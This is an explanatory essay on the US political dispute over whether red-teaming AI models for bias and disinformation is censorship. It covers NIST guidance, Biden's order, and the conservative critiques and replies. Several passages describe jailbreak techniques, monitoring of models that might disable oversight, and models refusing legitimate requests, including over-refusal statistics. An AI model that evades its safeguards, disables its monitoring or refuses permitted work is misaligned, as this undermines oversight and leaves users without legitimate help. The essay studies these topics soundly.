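# Is Testing AI for Bias and Disinformation a Form of Censorship? The Conservative Critique and the Replies

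## What is red-teaming, and why did it come to cover bias and disinformation?

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful, false or forbidden output. AI companies do it before they release a new model, partly to learn what a malicious user could get out of it. In 2023 and 2024, President Joe Biden's administration promoted red-teaming in a series of documents, asking companies to test for bias and disinformation as well as for output that could help with weapons or hacking. Many American conservatives argue that, by doing so, the government pushed companies to suppress lawful conservative speech. Defenders of the testing reply that biased and false output does real harm and that companies should look for it. Much of the argument depends on what the tests consist of and which of the government's requests were legally binding.

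### Language models and post-training

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers requests in words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In the first stage of training, the developer gives the model a stretch of text, has it guess the next word or piece of a word, compares the guess with the real continuation, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its guesses slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

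Plausible text is not always true. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary technical standards, describes confident falsehoods as a natural result of how generative models are designed in its guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024). A model that reproduces the statistical patterns of its training text will sometimes produce accurate statements and sometimes inaccurate or contradictory ones. It will also reproduce the stereotypes and slurs in that text, just as it reproduces the grammar and chemistry.

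A model at this stage is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions, so developers put it through post-training, which shapes how it answers and what it refuses. First, people write sample answers and the model trains on them. Then human raters, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The developer writes the raters' guidelines, so if it instructs them to prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make nerve gas, the finished model will usually refuse. Developers can also leave the model as it is and add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers.

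### How an exercise runs

Companies organise red-team exercises differently, and NIST describes the practice as still evolving. But most exercises go through roughly the same stages, and many of NIST's suggestions in AI 600-1 correspond to particular stages.

The developer first chooses a risk and decides what would count as a failure. If the risk is that a chatbot will write fake news reports about closed polling stations, the testers need to know whether clearly labelled satire counts as a failure, and whether a report about an invented town does. This step is harder for bias. NIST concedes in a footnote that people may disagree about when a difference in how a system treats two groups amounts to a harm, because it is hard to say what the right baseline for comparison is.

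Some risks call for testers who specialize in biology or computer security, while others suit ordinary members of the public, particularly in large numbers, because they bring experiences that engineers lack. NIST also describes mixed teams, in which experts check or rewrite the prompts of lay testers. In other teams, an AI system generates some of the attacks, which costs less than using people alone. NIST recommends using testers who did not build the model and forming teams that are diverse in demography and profession.

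The testers then attack the model. They may begin with a plain request and, if the model refuses, disguise it as fiction, split it into innocent-looking parts or put it in another language. Writing prompts to get around a model's restrictions is called jailbreaking. Tests for bias often need no trickery. In a counterfactual test, the tester submits the same request twice with one detail changed, such as the sex of a job applicant, and compares the answers. NIST also suggests prompts with almost no context, such as "leader" or "bad guys", which leave the system to fill in what sort of person appears.

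Afterwards the team records its prompts and the model's answers, grades the failures by severity, and checks whether they recur, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. The developer may do more post-training, add a filter, change the rules for users, or delay the release. Then the testers try again. The team's report goes to whoever can approve the release, and companies often publish a summary. NIST advises developers to set minimum standards for that decision and to document how they used the test results in making it.

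A red team can show that a failure is possible, but it is much less suited to showing how often the failure happens in ordinary use. NIST warns that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess a system's reliability, that laboratory results may not carry over to real conditions, and that red-team findings need further analysis before anyone bases policy on them.

### From war games to chatbots

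The name "red-teaming" comes from the Cold War, when American planners staged war games with a blue team playing their own side and a red team playing the Soviet one. The red team's job was to think like the enemy. By the 1970s the US military was applying the same idea to computers, sending "tiger teams" to break into its own systems, and commercial security firms later made a business of it. In that setting people rarely argue about what counts as a failure, because the test is whether the intruder got in.

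The earliest attacks on machine-learning systems were also of this kind. Researchers altered images slightly so that a program misread them, or corrupted the data from which a system learned. Chatbots changed red-teaming because the output of a broken chatbot is mostly speech. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its launch, after users got it to post racist messages. The company plainly regarded the episode as a product failure, even though nobody had stolen anything.

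By 2022 AI laboratories were publishing research on red-teaming in this wider sense. A team at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. The team also looked for leaked personal data and for groups of people the chatbot discussed more offensively than others. Anthropic paid members of the public to provoke its models and released nearly 39,000 of their attacks. In March 2023 OpenAI published an account of GPT-4's risks that covered biased output and disinformation as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

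Companies had begun testing for offensive and discriminatory output before the White House asked them to commit to it. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a news story on the July 2023 commitments, reports that most of the firms involved already ran internal red-team exercises.

### The government documents

The first of the federal documents was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which NIST published in January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law shortly before Biden took office. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists the characteristics of a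 trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and being "fair – with harmful bias managed".

NIST uses "harmful bias" to mean systematic unfairness in an AI system's output or decisions. The agency distinguishes bias embedded in institutions and data, statistical bias from unrepresentative samples, and bias in human judgement, and it holds that all three can arise without any intent to discriminate. It also says that bias is not always bad and that standards of fairness are hard to define because they differ between cultures. One of the framework's measurement goals is for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

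On July 21, 2023 the White House announced a set of promises from seven companies, which JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to red-team their models internally and externally and to give significant attention to five areas:

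- biological, chemical and radiological risks;
- hacking;
- the effects of connecting models to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment;
- the capacity of models to copy themselves;
- "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

The list did not include disinformation, but the companies separately addressed deceptive content by promising watermarks or similar marks so that people could recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on new models, with the results of adversarial testing and a discussion of effects on fairness and bias. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market.

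The commitments were not legally binding. *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, noted that the announcement gave no method for holding the companies to their word. But the White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. The charge of coercion depends partly on whether companies felt free to decline such requests.

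Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its opening paragraph lists bias and disinformation, along with fraud and discrimination, among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour, limitations and the risks of misuse, but not false output.

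The order gave NIST 270 days to write several pieces of guidance, including a generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework and guidelines for red-team tests, especially of the most powerful models. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content. NIST released the companion, AI 600-1, on July 26, 2024, the day of the deadline, according to its web page *Executive Order Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

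### What AI 600-1 recommends

NIST's AI 600-1 lists twelve risks and many suggested actions, all of them voluntary. Its definition of red-teaming is close to the one in Biden's order, but adds "inaccurate" outputs to the harmful and discriminatory ones that testers should look for.

Under harmful bias, NIST gives the example of image generators that show too few women, members of racial minorities and disabled people when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. Another example is a language model that works less well in some dialects or in languages other than English. The description of the risk refers to race, gender, disability and other legally protected categories, and does not mention political opinion. NIST recommends that developers:

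- run standard question sets that measure stereotyping, denigration and hateful content;
- compare a system's performance across demographic groups, using red-teaming with the counterfactual and low-context prompts described above;
- examine the training data for imbalances, and check what any filtering of hate speech has done to it;
- develop some of their measures together with the communities affected.

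When a developer finds skewed output, NIST suggests fixes such as rebalancing the data, changing how the system ranks its outputs, or training the model against those failures.

NIST treats disinformation as an information integrity issue and distinguishes it from misinformation, which is false or misleading content produced without intent to deceive. Disinformation is meant to deceive or cause harm. A chatbot that invents a court case produces misinformation, while a propagandist who uses it to write a hundred fake testimonials produces disinformation, even though the chatbot may be working as designed. In NIST's example, a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread widely online and briefly moved the stock market.

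Many of the actions under this heading involve tracing where content came from, through watermarks and similar records. Others deal with the content itself. NIST advises developers to compare a system's output with known facts, review it for potential misinformation, and use fact-checking techniques, particularly when information comes from multiple or unknown sources. It also recommends filters to prevent "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". This goes beyond testing, because a filter stops the output from reaching the user.

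### What was mandatory

Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and most of Order 14110 placed no direct duty on private companies. The main exception for AI developers was a reporting requirement, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to put the requirement into effect within 90 days.

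The requirement applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, what the Federal Register text calls dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious danger to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>.

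Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", or self-replication. The order's list does not name bias or disinformation, although the phrase about influencing events is vague and the order does not explain it. Companies also had to describe their safety measures, but the reporting clause did not require a model to reach a particular score before release.

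The reporting duty referred to NIST's separate guidelines on red-team tests, not to AI 600-1, which NIST wrote under a different clause that asked for a companion to the Risk Management Framework. A company could therefore ignore everything in AI 600-1 about bias and false content without breaching the reporting requirement. However, the order's definition of red-teaming was broad enough to let the separate guidelines cover discriminatory output too.

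Voluntary guidance might have become law in one area, critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to include the Risk Management Framework in safety guidelines for that infrastructure, and told officials to then take steps towards making suitable parts of the guidelines compulsory. The guidelines were for infrastructure operators and concerned chatbot developers only indirectly.

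President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, as Counsel Stack notes in its reprint of the US Code. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The review covered AI 600-1 but not the original framework, which rested on the act of Congress. Later that year, the new administration turned to NIST's guidance itself.

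## What do the conservative critics claim?

In none of these documents did Biden's officials tell a company to suppress a particular opinion. Critics who call the tests censorship therefore have to explain how voluntary guidance and one narrow reporting rule could have the same effect. Their explanation has five premises:

1. The federal government asked AI companies to test their models for bias and disinformation.
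2. Both terms are vague, and the people who apply them have politics of their own, usually left of centre.
3. Companies fear the agencies that regulate them, or soon might, so they treat a request as something close to an order.
4. To avoid bad findings, companies tune their models to stay away from anything a tester might mark as a failure.
5. The output that disappears is lawful, and most of it is conservative.

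The critics therefore conclude that the tests are de facto censorship. They argue that no official has to delete a statement because the model never produces it.

Critics rarely spell out every step of their argument, but Steve DelBianco came close in an interview for Wired. He runs NetChoice, a trade association whose members then included Amazon, Google and Meta. According to *A Trump Win Could Unleash Dangerous AI* (Geller, 2024), DelBianco objected to the rule that developers of the largest models report their red-team results. He called it de facto censorship because officials would be looking for bias and disinformation. He worried that a left-of-centre administration's tests would lead AI systems to limit what they produce to avoid raising those concerns.

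DelBianco bases his version of the critique on the one binding part of Biden's order. That strengthens the argument that the order was coercive but weakens the argument that it targeted content, because its initial list of results to report did not include bias or disinformation.

### Vague terms and partisan testers

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the complaint in stronger terms. On September 13, 2024 he wrote to the head of RAND, a research organisation that had helped the White House draft Biden's order. Cruz called the order's safety section a "plan to control speech" and wrote that companies would have to report how well their models conformed with "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also claimed that the order let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI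 model. That was wrong, because the reporting duty began at a computing threshold that only the very largest models would reach.

Cruz had a stronger case against the vocabulary. He complained of "amorphous" harms and quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had said that the risks of AI included threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable, a list that could cover almost any subject. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that at a committee meeting on July 31, 2024, five days after NIST released its guide to generative AI, Cruz mocked the "extraordinary" risks the guide listed, including misinformation and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases". Earlier that month he had told a hearing that regulators' talk of stopping "bias" or "misinformation" in AI is "code for 'speech police'", according to the Senate Commerce Committee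 text of his remarks. NIST gives him some support in its own footnote, where it concedes that people may disagree about when a difference in treatment becomes a harm.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, is less troubled by vague terms than by the possibility that a true statement will fail the test. AI "should not be taught to lie", he said in a 2024 talk at the Milken Institute, even when the truth is politically incorrect. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* quotes the talk and gives an example of what worries him: a developer who wants an image generator to stop drawing every professional as white can overcorrect and get an all-Black portrait of America's founding fathers. The chief executive example in NIST's guide is a milder case. Most heads of large American companies are men, so a generator that draws mostly men is roughly accurate, yet a tester following NIST's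 example could still mark it down.

Axios replies that it is naive to expect AI to report "the truth" when Americans disagree about so many facts, from the inflation rate to the result of the 2020 election. This is a fair answer to Musk, but it helps Cruz's case, because a test for false output has to follow somebody's judgement when the facts are in dispute. The charge of vagueness is much weaker for undisputed facts, as with a fake notice that a polling station has closed.

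Cruz's evidence about who would do the judging mainly concerns RAND. His letter cites two contracts from the Department of Homeland Security, one in September 2021 to study which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information, and one in June 2022 to plan research on countering it. It also cites an April 2024 RAND paper on generative AI, in which two researchers suggested that the government might set requirements for basic content moderation, possibly including filters on what users type and what models answer. So RAND had worked on disinformation before it advised on AI, and some of its researchers were open to rules on moderation. But Biden's order contained no such rules, and the overlap Cruz documents is between projects at a large institution. His claim that "the very same" individuals had helped to censor social media posts goes much further than that evidence.

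### Why companies would comply

The argument depends most on the claim that companies are afraid to ignore voluntary guidance, because otherwise the guidance is only advice. At the July hearing, Cruz spoke of "supposedly-optional" best practices. His point was that a company facing years of possible regulation cannot safely ignore an agency's suggestions, even if doing so carries no penalty today.

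Yet Cruz also accused AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating the dangers of their own products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding the result. In these July 31 remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed one of the bills before the committee that day, according to the newsletter Transformer. The bill would have given a firm legal footing to the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Biden administration had set up at NIST. A company can fear a regulator and still try to shape its rules, but if the large developers wanted this oversight, their cooperation is poor evidence that they were frightened into it.

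Companies tune their models to avoid embarrassing output, but the critics need to show that official requests pushed them further than the market would have. Axios describes guardrails as quick fixes by firms that were racing to sell generative AI and did not want to spend months retraining it. Those firms had customers and reputations to protect under any president, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay in 2016.

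### Whose speech disappears

The word "lawful" is fairly easy to defend. American law punishes some falsehoods, such as fraud and defamation, but most political misinformation and most offensive opinions are legal. It is harder to show that the lost speech is mostly conservative, and critics have usually asserted this rather than demonstrated it. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Tech Policy Press' *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* (2024) describes the pledge as tucked into a long list of grievances. JD Vance, then the Republican vice-presidential candidate, said that one of the biggest risks of AI was an "insane political bias" against conservatism in chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future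 of AI* (2024).

A model could lean left for reasons unrelated to red-teaming. NewsBusters' *AI Race Continues* (2025), published by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias, blames licensing deals between AI companies and outlets such as the Associated Press and The Washington Post. It argues that models that learn from those outlets will give left-leaning answers. If that is right, a company could stop all testing for bias and disinformation and still have a slanted model.

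### The House report

In December 2024, the staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, the fullest official statement of the argument. The report distinguishes between AI-powered censorship and censored AI.

AI-powered censorship means using software to find and suppress what people write. A program can scan millions of posts, flag those that match a description of misinformation and pass them to a platform for removal. The same subcommittee had complained in February 2024 that the National Science Foundation was paying universities and nonprofits to develop such tools. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, repeats the findings in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (2026) and says some research teams received grants of several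 million dollars.

With censored AI, the restriction is in the model itself. The House staff accused the Biden administration of pressing developers to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs", and wrote that AI companies, including Google, had "raced to comply". This kind of restriction is harder to notice. Someone whose post vanishes from Facebook knows that it was there and can complain, but someone who asks a chatbot about immigration cannot know how it would have answered with different post-training. The restriction is also further from censorship in the ordinary sense, because no person's speech has been removed.

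The staff made four recommendations:

- The federal government should stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data where these concern "misinformation" or "bias".
- It should not fund research that serves censorship.
- It should not work with foreign bodies on AI rules that lead to censorship.
- Congress should avoid needless AI regulation, because regulation gives officials leverage over companies.

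The last of these follows from the claim about fear. If companies comply because an agency could hurt them, even a rule that never mentions speech adds to the pressure.

Republicans have since tried to act on the report. In 2025 Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked Apple, Microsoft and other technology companies for documents on AI and possible collusion with the Biden administration, according to Billy House (2025), in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*. In June 2026 Rep. Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act. It would let citizens sue individual federal employees for coercing an AI provider to alter outputs or training data on the basis of viewpoint, or for merely encouraging it to do so, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). Because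 the bill covers encouragement, it would apply to advice as well as threats, perhaps including some of the voluntary suggestions that NIST makes.

### The social media precedent

Many conservatives find the argument persuasive because they believe they have already seen it happen. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Biden's officials repeatedly urged social media companies to act against posts the officials considered false. In a May 2024 report, House investigators described a months-long White House campaign directed at Facebook, Google and Amazon. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) summarises their conclusion that, by the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in ways that answered the administration's criticism. States and individual users challenged such pressure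 in court, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that they had no standing to sue. Cruz began his letter to RAND with a phrase from the dissent in that case.

Conservative critics rely heavily on one episode. In early 2021 Facebook removed claims that the coronavirus was man-made. It reversed the policy that May, and several American intelligence agencies later judged, without much confidence, that a laboratory leak was the more likely origin. Conservatives conclude that "misinformation" can mean a claim that the authorities dislike one year and take seriously the next. A post can go back up once the policy changes, but a model trained to reject the idea would have kept rejecting it until someone retrained it.

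Conservatives also often cite the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created to protect computer networks and which set up a team to counter misinformation. In October 2025, Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a report on the agency shortly before a hearing on what the committee called the jawboning of technology companies, meaning informal government pressure on them to suppress speech. His staff warned in the report that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were now turning to AI, and that Congress should remember CISA before it created any new AI agency. They feared that an agency set up to work on security could end up policing opinions. NIST's documents, which list bias and disinformation alongside biological weapons, look to them like an early stage of the same process.

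The comparison has a weak point. In the social media disputes, officials complained about specific posts, accounts and policies, and the company often answered. NIST's guidance describes general types of failure for a company to look for, and the company decides what to fix. The Covid emails are good evidence that officials will pressure companies when they care about a subject, but not that anybody did so over a chatbot.

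### Critics who want different things

The critics agree much more about Biden's guidance than about what should replace it. Some want the government to leave the subject alone. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reported that on July 31, 2024, Cruz offered a series of amendments to limit federal oversight of AI. According to Transformer, one of the amendments the committee accepted would have required the president to forbid agencies to issue guidance saying, for instance, that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". The bill never became law. Digital Liberty, a free-market group, also opposes the jawboning of AI companies, and its *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* faults both parties, saying that President Trump "will not let the practice die out completely". But the group wants NIST to write free speech into its standards,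 so it does not object to federal guidance as such.

Others want government to enforce neutrality. The Media Research Center opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because states would lose the power to forbid censorship by AI companies. Its models were laws that Texas and Florida had passed to stop social media platforms from removing political speech. NetChoice, DelBianco's association, sued to block both laws, arguing that a private company has a First Amendment right to decide what it publishes. The two groups also define "censorship" differently. NetChoice uses the word only for government action, while NewsBusters applies it even to the notes that users of Musk's platform X attach to misleading posts.

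Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the worry about private power. In *Claude shows the future* (2026), he connects AI with the earlier suppression of conservatives on Facebook and Twitter, and warns that AI companies could deny their tools to lawful groups with disfavoured views. He has also defended a Republican bill in Utah that the White House reportedly opposed. In Blaze Media's *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* (2026), he says the bill would make developers of the most advanced models disclose serious risks, plan for safety, report major problems and protect whistleblowers. The bill concerns disclosure more than testing. Kendal thinks the administration has confused using regulation to enforce an ideology with asking powerful firms to be open about danger.

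Some social conservatives go further and ask for compulsory tests. *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (Cochrane, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, in which 82% of Americans and 90% of Trump voters supported mandatory AI safety testing. The paper adds that 87% want tests for broader risks to children and families. The institute campaigns for such rules, and respondents who favour "safety testing" may have different tests in mind. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that conservative voters dislike AI testing in general.

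Cochrane, a fellow at the institute, wants the government to develop tests for whether models flatter or manipulate vulnerable people. A presidential commission would collect families' concerns, federal officials would turn them into standards, and companies would have to take part in testing to win government contracts. This is close to what conservatives disliked in Biden's approach, though it targets different harms and involves more compulsion. "Manipulative" is about as open to interpretation as "biased", and a future Democratic administration could decide what it covers.

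Republican politicians are divided in similar ways. Senators Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker helped lead the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute that Cruz attacked, according to a press release distributed by Publicnow (2024). The same week, Senator John Thune welcomed the committee's approval of his own bill on transparency and accountability for the highest-impact uses of AI, which his office described as "basic rules of the road" in *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). In 2025 Blackburn worked with Cruz on a ban on state AI laws and then helped defeat it, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Musk has at times supported safety-testing requirements while attacking guardrails against offensive output as "woke". His position is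 consistent if one separates tests for dangerous abilities from tests for unwelcome opinions, which the Biden-era documents listed together.

The Trump administration's position has also shifted. In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported, a powerful new model had led officials to reconsider. Cochrane attributes the change to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of security flaws in critical software, and says the White House was considering safety tests for federal contractors.

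### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

On September 18, 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, applied the argument to a new target in a post on X, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026). He was answering a proposal made that month by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. Amodei's example was METR, a nonprofit known for measuring how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own.

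Trust and safety teams write and enforce a platform's rules. According to Sacks, social media companies created these teams during media panics over Russia and Covid to censor conservatives and dissidents with the help of left-wing campaign groups. He wrote that the plan now was to put "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. Sacks predicted that whenever the evaluators failed to get their way, they would tell the press that the company was endangering humanity. He expected the resulting censorship to be "far more comprehensive, but also more subtle".

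His history is doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?* summarises work by the law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Ari Ezra Waldman, who begin their account of the field in 1996, when Congress shielded websites from most liability for what users post. Companies then developed rules and hired staff to deal with nudity, graphic violence and hate speech. These teams long predate the arguments about Russia and Covid, though those arguments made them more political. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes how the teams have since weakened, with rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft and political pressure on platforms to stop removing misinformation.

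Three days after Sacks's post, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, made a longer case in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It argues that people who once policed speech on social media are moving into AI safety. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's account. One would have delayed Trump's posts by seven days. Another would have made users watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing posts that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on grants for experiments in public participation on questions such as how chatbots should treat disputed viewpoints.

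That is a real connection between moderating social media and deciding what chatbots may say. But Ovadya was advising on a grant program, and his career is little evidence about METR. In its summary, the foundation complains that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. A critic can reasonably ask who chose the evaluators and who pays them, but the answers would not show what the evaluators test.

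The defence of the evaluators rests on what they would be asked to do. *Woke Elitists Won't Save Us From AI* (Welborn, 2026), a hostile post on the conservative site HotAir, quotes Amodei's description of the job, which would be to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. Alignment here means whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend. The work concerns dangerous capabilities and loss of control, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon or tries to disable its own monitoring, and not a chatbot's opinions on abortion or immigration. Sacks's post linked to the AI Evaluator Forum, which the research lab Transluce, in *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest.

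Sacks told CBS News that AI developers are responsible for making their products safe, but that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He would rely on product liability, which would let people sue a company whose system did damage, and he opposes any requirement that models be approved in advance (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He objects to outsiders who have inside access but do not answer to the company.

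His description is partly accurate on that point, because Amodei did propose giving employee-level access to people who would work for someone else and report incidents. But in the wording Welborn quotes, each company "commits to giving" that access, so the plan relies on the companies' own promises, and the original argument about government pressure doesn't apply to it. The argument would apply if Congress made evaluators compulsory, which the Foundation for Freedom Online says some people in the industry and the press want.

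The foundation also warns that whoever defines "aligned" AI gains influence over what AI systems say. The word is vague enough that an evaluator could stretch it to cover political values as well as loss of control. But an evaluator who can examine the training process could find out whether a company had quietly tuned its model against conservatives, which users cannot tell from the answers alone.

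## How does testing for bias and disinformation change what a model says?

The critics' case depends on companies tuning their models to avoid anything a tester might mark as a failure. Red-teamers cannot do that alone, since they only produce a record of prompts and answers. Other people decide what was wrong with an answer, what the model should have written instead, and how to make it write that next time, and politics can influence any of these decisions.

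Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a social media post arguing that a county should end voting by mail. The model writes a persuasive post that cites an invented number of forged ballots. The opinion is lawful and widely held, but the number is false and voters might believe it, so the tester reports the answer as possible disinformation. The tester's choice of what to ask is itself political. If the team never requests a post against voter ID laws, it will not discover that the model also invents numbers of voters turned away at the polls, and the company will correct only one side's falsehoods.

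### Labelling the answer

Someone now has to decide whether the answer broke the company's own rules. The tests in OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, for example, check whether a model complies with requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content. The people who write the policy therefore make the most important judgement. A company's "disinformation" policy could ban inventing facts about elections, which would rule out the false number but not the argument. It could also ban undermining confidence in elections, which would rule out the argument too, along with a lot of ordinary campaigning.

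Labellers then apply the policy to individual answers. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to compare answers, judge their safety and attack its models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The company's own policy experts write the scenarios for longer test conversations, in which another Claude model plays the user.

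Labellers often disagree, either because some misapply a clear rule or because they read an ambiguous rule in different ways. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tries to tell these causes apart by modelling how each labeller decides. A company can give a careless labeller more instruction, but it has to rewrite an ambiguous policy.

Neither remedy helps when labellers understand the rule but have different values. *PluriHarms* (2026) studied how people rate the harmfulness of requests to AI systems and found patterns in their disagreements. Political affiliation, among other traits, affected how much weight people gave to possible harm to children.

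Some of the political differences do not run in the direction the critics would expect. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media content about American elections. Conservatives tended to use the label "speculation" less, which was the largest ideological difference, but they used "hate speech" more. The effects were generally small. Even for speculation, the strength of the association was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A labelling team with few conservatives would probably flag somewhat more election speculation, such as the post about mail ballots, and perhaps a little less hate speech.

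*ModelCitizens* (2025) found similar differences between members of a group and outsiders. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that members recognised, and sometimes saw harm in content that members considered harmless. Involving affected communities, as NIST advises, might therefore remove some restrictions as well as add others.

### Choosing a better answer

If the labellers decide that the post broke the policy, the company needs examples of what the model should have written. The company could delete the invented number and keep the argument, which gives the user the post they asked for. It could keep the argument but add a paragraph on the evidence that mail voting is safe, which changes the user's message. Or it could have the model refuse, which suppresses a lawful opinion because of a factual error. All three would pass the next test for false numbers. Refusal is the safest choice for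 a company that counts only harmful answers, because a refusal makes no factual claims that could be wrong.

The developer then retrains the model on many such examples. Retraining does not insert an exact rule, so the effect can spread to requests nobody labelled, such as a question about how officials check signatures on mail ballots.

Results in biology look like this kind of spillover. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that three leading models refused more than half of a set of requests written to be legitimate science. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so danger alone cannot explain its refusals.

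A model's willingness to write political speech can also change by accident. SpeechMap, an open research project, asks models to write contentious speech and records how often they comply. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied 98.2% of the time when it reasoned step by step before answering, but 62.6% of the time when it answered directly. SpeechMap's explanation is that training a model to reason can skew its other behaviour unless the developer monitors that behaviour.

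More careful training can teach a model to separate the harmful part of a request from the rest. When Anthropic's testers asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, which would also have worked on real voters.

### Filters and standing instructions

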